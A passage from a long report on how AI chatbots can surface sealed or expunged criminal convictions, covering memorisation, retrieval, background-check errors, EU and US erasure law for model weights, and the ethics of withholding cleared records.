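An uploaded document may be older than the sealing order. A landlord might upload a background report from September 2026, when the record was still open, and ask for a summary in December. The report was accurate when the screening firm wrote it, and nothing in it shows that a judge has since sealed the record. A newer report may also be out of date if the firm has not updated its copy of the record.

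Models also invent facts about people. Staufer and Morehouse tested models on 100 made-up names, about which there was nothing to recall. Most models still produced guesses, though less consistently than for famous people. Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, showed almost no confidence in its guesses about these names, which suggests that developers can discourage this behaviour. In other cases, confidence was a poor guide to truth. Many models, for example, repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" as a person's handedness.

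Private individuals are exposed to this too. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) mentions a false quotation that a model attributed to one of the paper's co-authors. The consequences can be far worse. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, filed a complaint after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. A court can't seal a conviction that never happened, so a system that only checks for cleared records would miss such a case.

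| Route | When the claim enters | Would removing the twelve pages help? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | During training | Only for later models, and only if their developers use fresh copies of the web |
| Retrieval | When someone asks | Yes, once search indexes and stored copies catch up |
| Uploaded document | When the user supplies it | No |
| Invention | When the model writes its answer | No, because there may be no page behind the claim |

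### Why the order does not arrive

The order came too late for the existing model because Ms R.'s conviction was still an open public record when the developer collected the training text in early 2026. Even if the developer had checked every name against Virginia's files, it would have found no reason to remove hers. The developer could leave the pages out of the next model's training data, but only if someone tells it about the order. Web archives also keep old copies, so a page that a newspaper deletes in 2027 can still turn up in training data in 2028.

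The person whose record was cleared has the most reason to tell the developer, but may not know about the order either. Connecticut had erased the records of all 170,000 eligible people by July 2026, according to state figures in *After years of delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog* (Ingram, 2026). An opinion piece by Baber (2026) is headlined *CT erased 170,000 criminal records. Most of those people don't know it*. In Delaware, officials had expunged close to 280,000 low-level crimes by October, but some people didn't know whether their records had been cleared, according to *Delaware accelerates criminal expungements but some don't know if records are cleared* (Hill, 2026).

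The best figures on awareness come from *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025), which reports a survey of 800 people with arrest or conviction records in Pennsylvania, Utah and Michigan. Between 54% and 71% of them had not heard of their state's clean-slate law, and people who don't know about the law are unlikely to ask an AI company to respect it.

States also fall behind in carrying out their own laws. Utah paused new automatic clearings in 2024 to work through a backlog. By March 2024, Connecticut had cleared the records of 13,600 people instead of the 80,000 it should have reached, partly because of outdated technology. In 2022, researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab copied records from official court websites for four Pennsylvania counties and found more than 200,000 charges that met the state's criteria for automatic sealing but were still public.

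Even a court's official website is an unreliable source for a chatbot. If a model finds a conviction there, the law may require that record to be closed. The absence of a record does not prove that a court cleared it, since the search may have missed the person.

### Stale copies and namesakes

Background-check firms have far more reason than AI developers to keep up with clearing orders, so their performance gives some idea of what to expect from AI systems. Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, analysed thousands of commercial background checks in five states with laws that automatically clear arrests and charges that did not lead to a conviction. On average, 2% of the checks still showed records that the law had restricted. Comparable states without such laws had much higher rates. Chien estimates, from changes in Pennsylvania and Nebraska after their laws took effect, that the laws cleared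 two-thirds or more of eligible records.

The 2% figure understates the problem for people with cleared records, because it is a share of all the checks in the sample, including those on people who had nothing to restrict. If automatic clearing reaches two-thirds of eligible records, up to a third of them stay visible. A single leftover entry can also undo most of the benefit of clearing the others. In the two states Chien examined for this, between 47% and 60% of people with restrictable charges had no other charges, so full compliance would have left them with a clean report. Chien expects the problem to grow as states extend automatic clearing to convictions, because the rules for clearing convictions are more complicated.

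Smaller studies that start from the person have bleaker results. Chien cites work by Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart, who compared the official state records of 101 people with commercial reports about them. They found at least one false entry in 60% of the reports from regulated firms and 50% of those from unregulated ones. About nine in ten reports of either kind also omitted something in the official record. These errors include mistaken identity and other problems as well as expired records, so the percentages are not comparable with Chien's 2%. In a survey of people who had obtained expungements, 10% said an expunged conviction had definitely shown up in a background check and 47% were not sure.

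States that sell court data in bulk can pass removals on to their customers. Pennsylvania's courts supply bulk buyers with a "LifeCycle file", which lists cases the buyers must delete from their own databases. Chien argues for more duties of this kind, imposed through regulation or through the contracts under which states sell the data. The file suits a company that stores each case as a separate entry, because the company can match the list to its entries and delete them. A developer could also use the file to clean court data before training. It could not use the file to find the twelve articles about Ms R, because newspaper articles seldom give case numbers, or to delete a case from a trained model, because the model's weights contain no entry for it.

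The developer would also need to know which Ms R. the order concerns. Mistaken identity is a common cause of errors in background checks, even though screening firms usually have a date of birth. A news report may give only a name, an age and a town. If the developer blocked her name in connection with shoplifting, the block would also cover another woman with the same name whose record is still open. If it tried to block only the reports about Ms R. and got the match wrong, its system could go on reporting the sealed conviction or, worse, attach it to the other woman.

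### Telling a system without telling everyone

If a state published a list of cleared people for AI developers to download, anyone could search it to find out whether a tenant or an ex-husband had a criminal record. The list would be easier to use than the court files the state had just closed. Virginia avoids this by sealing the order that contains the names.

Publishing a hash of each name, a code that is easy to compute from the name but hard to reverse, would not help much. A landlord could still compute the hash for "Ms R." and see whether it was on the list. Including the date of birth in each hash makes guessing harder, but a landlord normally has the applicant's date of birth too. A chatbot can also leak the list if it refuses questions about old convictions only for people with cleared records, because each refusal reveals that the person has one.

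If people request removal individually, no one needs to keep a list of cleared records. Search engines already work this way in Europe. Google received an average of 47,000 requests a month to delist pages, 84% of them from private individuals, according to 2019 figures cited by Staufer. Google approved requests about sensitive subjects such as crime more often than those about professional or political information. Applicants have to prove their identity and supply the address of each page, which largely avoids confusion between people with the same name.

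A request to an AI developer is harder to make because there may be no page to cite. Ms R. would have to describe the conviction herself, disclosing it to a company that may never have linked it to her. She would have to do this with every developer, and each would end up holding a small list of people with cleared records. In Staufer and Morehouse's study, 72% of participants wanted language models to erase or correct the personal data they generate, but that doesn't mean they would file a request. In Michigan, only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement when they had to petition for it. A system that relies on requests to developers would probably reach few people too.

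A protected lookup service would leave the list with the state. A developer or screening firm would submit details of a record it already held, such as the court, date, offence and date of birth, and be told whether it could use the record. The service should give the same answer for a sealed record, a record that belongs to someone else and one that never existed, so that a refusal does not confirm a conviction. The operator would also have to limit who could ask and how often, or people could use the service to test guesses. It would need to protect the logs too, because they would show who had asked about whom.

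This could work well for a tenant-screening product, which typically has the necessary details and a customer waiting for a formal report, but much less well for a chatbot that has found an article with a name and a town. The service would also be only as current as the state's files, and those four Pennsylvania counties still had more than 200,000 open charges that should have been closed.

The third option is a general rule that a model does not, by default, report old, minor convictions of private individuals, whether or not a court has cleared them. Nobody has to be notified that a record was cleared, and a refusal does not reveal that a record exists. The rule also protects people who qualify for sealing but are still waiting for it, people who share a name with someone who was convicted, and people for whom the model would otherwise invent a minor conviction.

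The rule would also hide many records that are still lawfully open, including some that a user has good reason to ask about. To apply it, the model must decide who is a private individual, which offences are minor and how old a record must be. It must also recognise people's names, and *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) shows that models sometimes fail to do so when a name is ambiguous. The paper also cites evidence that many older name-recognition tools work better for some demographic groups than for others. If language models share that weakness, the rule would protect some groups less well than others.

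| | Individual request | Protected lookup | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The person, with each developer | The state and each developer | Each developer, once |
| Reaches people who don't know their record is cleared | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it may disclose | The conviction, to the developer | Which people someone is asking about, to the operator | Nothing about any particular person |
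| Namesakes | Manageable with proof of identity | Manageable if the asker has a date of birth or case number | No need to tell them apart |
| Invented convictions | Only after the person has discovered them | Only if the system checks each claim before stating it | Yes, if the claim is of a kind the rule covers |
| Main weakness | Few people will use it | Needs details that news articles rarely contain | Also hides open records |

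A developer can combine these approaches. A general chatbot could follow the general rule and accept requests from people the rule fails to protect, while a screening product built on the same model checks each record with the state. For Ms R. in November 2026, only the general rule would work straight away, because she doesn't know there is anything to request and Virginia has no lookup service that a chatbot could use.

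## Do erasure laws apply to a trained model?

The EU's right to erasure covers personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The twelve pages about Ms R. meet that definition, and so do the developer's stored copies of them and any chatbot answer that names her. Lawyers disagree about whether the model's weights also contain personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question. If they do, she may be able to make the developer change or replace the model; otherwise, her rights extend only to the training files and the answers. In the United States, how a company stores a fact matters less, because state privacy laws generally don't cover facts that are already public.

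### The argument that weights hold no personal data

The best-known argument on this side is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, the German city's privacy regulator. The argument is based on how a model processes text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are fragments usually shorter than a word, and gives each one a number. The invented name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then sets the model's weights to reflect which tokens tend to follow others. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" becomes more likely than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. According to the paper, the model therefore contains patterns of the German language but not the name Mia Müller.

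The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, and each of these points to a particular person or to something they own. Hamburg's regulator relies on these rulings to argue that neither a word fragment like "ller" nor the weights connecting it to other fragments point to a person or their property. Denmark's regulator had already reached the same conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

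Researchers have nonetheless extracted names and phone numbers from models. Hamburg's regulator replies that an output may match the training text by coincidence, and that extraction usually takes a deliberate attack, technical skill and access to the training data to check the result. The Court of Justice considers only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort, and such attacks may be unlawful and take too much effort.

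If this is right, nobody can demand erasure from a stored model, though people keep their rights over training data and over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company could also lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

The token argument fails because it would also exclude ordinary databases, which store a name as separate characters that don't individually refer to anyone. A database entry is still personal data because a reader can get the name and the fact out together. The argument about effort is better, but it only fits some cases. It works for a passage that comes out only after thousands of engineered prompts, but not for a shoplifting conviction that a landlord can read about by typing "Who is Ms R.?" The landlord could check that answer against the 2016 articles without seeing the training data.

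### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, took a different view five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator had requested, accepts that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. Information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. Regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to it.

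A model that someone designed to supply personal data from its training, such as a clone of a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. For any other model, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

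The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available. A regulator may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anybody can download. The likelihood of obtaining the data must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model that reliably reveals facts about even one person fails the test.

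The developer has to produce the evidence for its claim. Regulators should look at how it chose its sources, what it filtered out, how it tested the model against attacks, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If the developer's documents do not support its claim, it may be in breach of the GDPR's accountability rule for that reason alone.

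A large chatbot trained on the open web would probably fail this test. Staufer's WikiMem tests found that even a fairly small Llama model had memorised facts about people with little web presence. *Language models with and without personal data*, a commentary from the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so the answer depends on how likely anyone is to use that prompt in a given application. That would favour Ms R. in a chatbot open to the public, because the obvious prompt is her name.

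However, a model may fail the EDPB's test because of what it has stored about footballers and ministers, without holding anything about her. The test decides whether the GDPR applies to the model at all, and an erasure request must still concern data about the person who makes it.

The EDPB and Hamburg also disagree about who bears the consequences of unlawful training. Under the EDPB's opinion, a company that deploys another developer's non-anonymous model should first make an appropriate check that the developer built it lawfully. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, a comparison of the competing views by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns that this check would take considerable effort. The check matters especially for convictions, because a developer that scraped crime reports may lack the legal authority that Article 10 requires.

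National regulators must take the utmost account of the opinion, but courts can disagree with it. Some academics support the opinion's central point. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that memorised training data could make the model itself personal data, and that personal data remain legally protected after publication.

### What the copyright rulings add

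Copyright courts have faced a similar technical question. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, because simple prompts made the models output them in recognisable form. The court reached this conclusion even though the models stored the lyrics as numbers spread across the weights. Models split lyrics into tokens just as they split names, so this reasoning counts against the token argument.

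It is of limited help to Ms R. Popular lyrics appear on many websites and models memorise them well, whereas her conviction appears on twelve pages. The law differs too, because copyright protects wording and data protection covers facts. A model could have learned that a court convicted her of shoplifting without being able to reproduce a sentence of any article. So a ruling that a model holds no copy of a text would not show that the model holds no personal data.

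A Hungarian press publisher has brought the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, against Google over the Gemini chatbot. In an advisory opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) recommended treating the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Gemini had trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discussed them anyway, partly in provisional terms, and took the view that training involves reproducing protected works. Szpunar treated retrieval as the part of the case that matters, and classed it as an online use of the publisher's articles. A data protection court could likewise rule on a chatbot's retrieval of pages about Ms R. without deciding what the model's weights contain.

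### The French procedure

France's regulator, the CNIL, considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), published on 5 January, explains what a developer should do when someone asks it to erase data from such a model.

The developer has to find the person's data in the training set. It usually does not know whose data it trained on, and the GDPR does not require it to keep identifying details just to answer requests. But the person may provide information to help, and the developer should tell them what it needs. For a collection of scraped pages too large to search by keyword, the CNIL suggests, but does not require, asking the person for the pages' web addresses and keeping an index of them. Ms R. could send the addresses of all twelve pages. The developer may ask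 for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who the person is.

The next step is to query the model. A developer that still has the training data can search it for information about the person, then test whether the model reproduces that information. The CNIL recommends a standing procedure for querying the model with carefully chosen prompts. The developer may also ask the person for prompts that reveal the data, such as the opening of an article for the model to complete. The developer's obligations to the person depend on the result.

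| What the developer finds | What the CNIL expects |
|---|---|
| The model has memorised data about the person | Confirm this, and give examples of the output if the person asked for a copy |
| The pages were in the training data, but the tests are inconclusive | Confirm that it trained on them and that the model may have stored them |
| The tests neither show memorisation nor rule it out | Tell the person that memorisation is possible |
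| The answer came from a web search or an attached database | Direct the request to whoever is responsible for that component |

*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed survey of the legal and technical literature, describes a potential loophole in the step where a developer identifies the person making a request. The CNIL accepts that a developer generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about someone who provides no further information. A developer that reads this broadly could answer almost every request by saying it cannot identify the person. Identification is a real difficulty, though, because the GDPR does not require controllers to collect extra data just to identify people, and attacking a model to see what it reveals about one person may expose others.

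If the model does hold the data, the CNIL regards removing the pages from the training data and retraining the model as the most effective remedy. Because retraining is expensive, the developer may handle many requests together when it next retrains. It normally has one month to respond, and may take two more for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person. If it cannot retrain within that time, it can filter the model's outputs in the meantime. It should also give its customers the updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it.

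Retraining is not always proportionate. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the computing power, staff time and money the developer would need, and the environmental impact. A developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to retrain a large language model to remove them. But if a model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, the developer must in principle offer a remedy. The CNIL also says that people whom a model wrongly links to criminal conduct have good reason to object. It does not discuss true convictions that the law has cleared. These seem closer to the insurance claim than to the public figure's request, since the person is private and could lose a home or a job if the conviction were disclosed.

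Graßhoff and colleagues cite a stricter reading of the right to erasure by Juliussen and others, who argue that a person can demand full retraining because no other method has been proven to guarantee removal. This would be hard to defend as a general rule, since one person's valid request could force a developer to repeat a training run costing many millions. The argument becomes stronger as developers retrain more often, because leaving twelve pages out of the training data costs very little if they were going to train a new model anyway.

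Where retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filters, provided the developer can show that people cannot get round them. It would rather developers use general rules that stop a system from producing personal data than keep a list of people who have objected, and it wants any such list kept secure. Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure, because the data stay in the model and people have repeatedly found ways around the filters.

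The CNIL's guidance and the EDPB's opinion do not fully agree on this point. CNIL's *AI* (2025), an earlier announcement, presents robust filters around a model as a way to prevent personal data processing. The EDPB says that anyone judging whether a model is anonymous should consider direct access to it, where filters around it have no effect. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Graßhoff and colleagues describe a related problem. Other companies build new models from the original, and its developer may not know that these models exist. Correcting the original would not correct them.

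### Enforcement so far

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person, but this would also have hidden everything else about them.

noyb (2025) brought a far more serious case on 20 March 2025, when it complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely called a child murderer. ChatGPT said he had received a 21-year sentence for killing two sons and trying to kill a third, and mixed this with his real home town and the right number of sons. OpenAI sent a standard reply to Holmen's own complaint. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine.

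The Holmen complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Ms R. could not make the same argument about an accurate record of a conviction.

The complaint also argued that the case should stay in Norway. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023, but the complaint called it "probably just a pro forma office" with no real power over the model. Ireland's regulator was nonetheless leading the case by 30 June 2025, according to noyb's case log, which shows the case still pending about ten months after the filing.

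Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, an online case summary, lists the allegations: training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, poor transparency, failing to report a data breach in March 2023, and no age checks for minors. The Garante also ordered a public awareness campaign, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

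According to Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, two legal scholars cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court annulled the fine against OpenAI on a single point of jurisdiction and never considered whether the company had broken the GDPR. Ireland's regulator had by then become the lead authority for OpenAI. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Because the ruling was only about jurisdiction, it gives developers almost no guidance on whether they may train on scraped personal data. It does make the Irish regulator more likely to handle complaints from any EU country about companies with their main establishment in Ireland.

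### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information that could be used to identify someone would not always have counted as personal, and developers could have used this to argue that weights fall outside the law. The member states rejected the change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) says they agreed on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition.

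The same position would make training easier to justify. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes a new Article 88bis, under which a company processing personal data "in the context of AI" would generally have a legitimate interest in doing so and would not need consent. The member states still opposed the clause in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls the result "digital expropriation", but he is a campaigner, and the text expressly refers to the existing right to object.

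The change would weaken a person's claim that the developer had no legal basis for training on their cleared record, but they could still object and then ask for erasure. Neither account of the text mentions a change to Article 10, so the separate restriction on conviction data would apparently remain. The change is not yet law. The Council cannot open talks until the European Parliament has its own position, and *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that Parliament had paused its work because its largest group was split.

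### American deletion rights

When Hamburg's paper appeared, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) described a growing international argument over the paper's conclusion. California took the opposite side in September 2024, when its governor signed AB 1008, which took effect the following January. The law amends the California Consumer Privacy Act to specify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. A company in California therefore cannot avoid the Act merely by arguing that its model stores numbers.

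AB 1008 does little for people with cleared records, although it looks like a clear answer to the European dispute. It changes the form that personal information may take but leaves the Act's exclusions in place. The Act does not cover publicly available information, which includes facts lawfully available from government records and facts that a company reasonably believes the mass media have lawfully made public. It also excludes truthful information of public concern that the company obtained lawfully. A local paper's report of a conviction fits these exclusions well. California's right to deletion is narrower still, since it covers only what a company collected from the person making the request, such as a user's chat logs, and not a journalist's article about them.

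AB 1008 might be more useful to someone in Holmen's position. The Act gives people a separate right to have inaccurate information corrected, and an invented murder conviction was never in a government record or a newspaper. It is less clear whether a false answer generated on request is information that the company "maintains".

Legislators wrote the exclusions partly with the First Amendment in mind. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. It held that a state can punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public significance only to serve a need of the highest order. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and treated creating and sharing information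 as speech. Developers could cite both precedents to challenge a statute ordering them to delete accurate information about convictions from their models.

A state law requiring companies to remove a conviction from a trained model might survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A state could also argue that its law regulates how companies store data and leaves people free to talk about the conviction. But the law would aim to stop people from learning about the conviction from the model, and American courts have generally been suspicious of laws aimed at communication.

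### Ms R. in Virginia and in France

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act lets Ms R., as a resident, ask large companies to delete data they obtained about her from other sources, which is a broader right than California's Act gives. But both Acts exclude publicly available information. The developer can no longer rely on the government's copy of her record, which is sealed, but the twelve reports are still on the web, and it could reasonably say that the media have lawfully made the conviction public. If the developer refused her request, she could not sue under the Act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. AB 1008 doesn't help her, because California's Act protects Californians. She can ask the developer to stop its chatbot from mentioning the conviction, and it may agree, but she probably cannot force it to.

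If she lived in France, the GDPR would apply to any developer offering its chatbot there. She could object and ask for erasure, sending the developer the twelve addresses and any prompts that made the chatbot mention the conviction. Virginia's sealing order does not bind a French regulator, but it would help her show that a landlord has no need to know about a ten-year-old shoplifting case. The restriction in Article 10 would also support her request.

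If the chatbot had found the pages by searching the web, her claim would resemble a delisting request and would probably succeed. If the model had memorised the conviction, the CNIL's guidance suggests that the developer should filter it out of answers now and leave the pages out of the next training run. Her claim would be weakest if the developer ran its prompts and the answers contained none of her data, and she would then learn only that the model might have stored it.

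If the developer refused, she could complain to the CNIL. The CNIL would probably pass the complaint to Ireland's regulator if the developer's main EU office were in Dublin, but would handle it itself if the developer had no EU office. Article 79 of the GDPR also lets her sue the developer in a French court without waiting for either regulator.

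## Should an AI system hold back a cleared record?

Ms R. probably cannot force a developer in Virginia to do anything about its chatbot. The developer could still choose to stop the chatbot from reporting her conviction, and whether it should is a moral question. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Clearing laws exist to stop an old record from shaping the rest of a person's life.
2. They work partly because old facts are hard to find.
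3. An AI assistant makes those facts easy to find for millions of users.
4. So an assistant that reports a cleared record defeats the purpose of the law, even where the report is lawful.

### What clearing is for

In *Chasing a Clean Slate*, Lageson and Corda (2024) trace the aims of American record clearing since the 1950s. Until the 1970s, its supporters saw it as part of rehabilitation, which they thought required some privacy. In the "tough on crime" decades that followed, politicians dismissed this concern. States have passed many clearing laws since about 2010, and Lageson and Corda argue that privacy now substitutes for rehabilitation as their justification, because a legislator can defend people's control over their data without seeming soft on crime. Under either justification, the aim is to let people find work and housing without the old conviction counting against them.

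Legislators may have intended something narrower. Virginia's legislators restricted employers, landlords and screening firms but not the news media, so a developer that applies the restriction more widely is arguably enforcing a law that nobody passed. This is a good argument against a legal duty to hold back cleared records, but a weaker one against doing so voluntarily. Leaving people free to repeat a fact doesn't imply that repeating it is harmless, and the First Amendment would probably have stopped Virginia from imposing a general ban anyway.

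There is also a moral reason that doesn't depend on any statute. Tunick (2013), in *Privacy and Punishment*, imagines wearing glasses that recognise faces while sitting next to a stranger on a plane. The glasses display a ten-year-old article about a jail sentence the stranger has completed for injuring someone while driving drunk, along with a photo of him making an obscene gesture, and the wearer asks for another seat. Tunick calls this nonlegal punishment and thinks it should meet the same standards as a court's sentence: the person must deserve it, it must be proportionate, and it must end at some point. Strangers can't meet those standards because they don't coordinate. Ten landlords may each turn Ms R. away, thinking this a small and reasonable response to shoplifting, without knowing that the others have done the same.

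However, Tunick's argument doesn't cover a landlord who is worried about the rent and has no wish to punish anyone. For that landlord, a single shoplifting conviction, followed by ten years without another, is probably little help in predicting how someone will behave as a tenant.

### Whether old facts are still hard to find

Anyone could read paper court files, but few people did, because they had to visit the courthouse and ask. Hood and Nissenbaum (2013), in *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, call this "practical obscurity". Bailey and Burkell, in the Ottawa Law Review, argue that online access removed the inconvenience and personal accountability of asking for a file. In their view, open access to personal details about parties and witnesses does little for transparency or access to justice, so courts should make access somewhat harder again.

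One could reply that search engines ended this obscurity long before chatbots existed. *Privatizing criminal stigma* estimates from two surveys of the US public that about 15% of Americans, or 38 million people, had searched online for conviction records in the previous year. In a summary for the Cato Institute, two researchers who studied expungement in Michigan mention the related worry that nobody can seal a record effectively in the internet age. If a landlord can find the twelve articles with an ordinary search, a chatbot that withholds the record protects Ms R. only a little.

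But the same surveys imply that about 85% of people had not gone looking. Someone who would never search for a criminal record may still ask an assistant what to know about an applicant, and the assistant can then bring up a conviction unprompted. Formal checks also leave out more than one might expect. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, surveyed hiring professionals and found that regulated screening companies carried out 85% of criminal checks for entry-level jobs. Only 9% of respondents said they searched court records themselves. In one large screening company's data on more than 11 million charges, no charge without a conviction appeared after the seven-year legal limit. Employers who switch from these companies to a general chatbot would lose that filter.

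### Contextual integrity

The twelve articles are public, but Tunick argues that whether a conviction counts as public is a policy choice, and cites Spain and other European countries that restrict access to conviction records. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum rejects the division between public and private facts altogether. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that people should collect and pass on information only in ways that fit the norms of the setting. She builds on Michael Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own standards of justice, so a person's standing in one sphere shouldn't settle their standing in another. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* quotes her later description of privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information". It gives the example of a patient who doesn't mind one doctor sending records to another but would object if the doctor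 sold them to a marketing company.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) lists the five features that describe any flow of information: the subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and norms for passing it on. The subject here is always Ms R., but the other four vary.

| | Newspaper, 2016 | Screening report, December 2026 | Chatbot, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A local reporter | A registered firm | A system open to anyone |
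| Recipient | Mostly local readers that week | A landlord with an application to decide | Anyone who types her name |
| Type of information | A new conviction | A sealed conviction | A sealed conviction |
| Norm for passing it on | The press may report open court | The firm must leave it out | None settled |

A new technology has no norms of its own, so the first step in the theory is to find an older setting that resembles the new one and check whether the flow of information breaks its norms. If it does, the flow is suspect, and the second step is to consider whether it is still justified because it serves broader moral and political values or the purpose of the setting. For a landlord's question, the natural comparison is tenant screening. A chatbot that reports the sealed conviction breaks the norm there and does little to help the landlord find someone who will pay the rent and look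 after the flat.

Diamantis objects that the result depends heavily on which comparison one chooses. Scholars once compared search engines to public libraries, and a chatbot developer could make the same comparison and conclude that users should be free to look up anything. Diamantis expects that judges applying the theory would tend to favour companies, which have more money and more experience in court. The problem is worse where no law applies, because the developer then judges its own case. But Virginia's legislators have already written down the norm for landlords and employers, which leaves the developer less room to choose. The theory is much less helpful when a neighbour or someone planning a first date asks about Ms R., since no statute covers what they may expect to learn.

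### Does clearing a record help?

Employers treat people with records worse. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, randomly varying whether the applicant had a felony conviction. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, reports that employers that asked about records called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without.

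A criminal record reduces earnings by less than simple comparisons suggest. In Sweden, adults with records earn about 30% less than similar adults without them. *Job Sorting and the Labor Market Effects of a Criminal Record* matches people charged for the first time to people whom the police suspected of a similar offence but never charged. In that comparison, a record cuts annual earnings by 5% and months in work by 2%. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market*, also attributes most of the American earnings gap to differences that existed before the record.

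The best-known evidence that clearing records helps is a 2020 study by J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr of nearly 30,000 expungements in Michigan. *Understanding the Intent and Impact of State-Initiated Record Clearing Policies* (Hustedt, Bechtel and Lattimore, 2025) reports that the study found wages rose by more than 22% on average in the year after an expungement, and that few recipients reoffended. But these people had gone five years without another conviction and then filed a petition, which few eligible people do. Someone who files may well be about to look for a better job, and might have found one without the expungement. Prescott and Starr could also properly measure reoffending only for people who obtained expungements.

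Agan and colleagues avoided this problem by studying records that disappeared without anyone asking. They linked criminal records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax data, and examined three policies:

- a federal rule that stops screening companies from reporting charges without a conviction after seven years, for jobs paying under $75,000;
- a stricter Maryland rule that also covers convictions;
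- Pennsylvania's automatic sealing of charges that did not lead to a conviction.

For Pennsylvania, the study compared people whose charges the state had sealed with people whose charges stayed open because they owed fines or fees. None of the three policies raised employment on average. The study cites an evaluation of New Zealand's clean-slate law that found no effect either.

Evidence from California provides a check on the Michigan result. A 2014 ballot measure let people have certain felony convictions reduced to misdemeanours, and a public defender's office obtained many of these reductions for people who had not asked. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) found gains among people who had probably requested the change and none among the larger group who had not. Telling some of that group about the change made no difference. Employers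 can still see a reduced conviction, so this is a weaker test than sealing, but it suggests that much of Michigan's 22% was due to differences in who applied.

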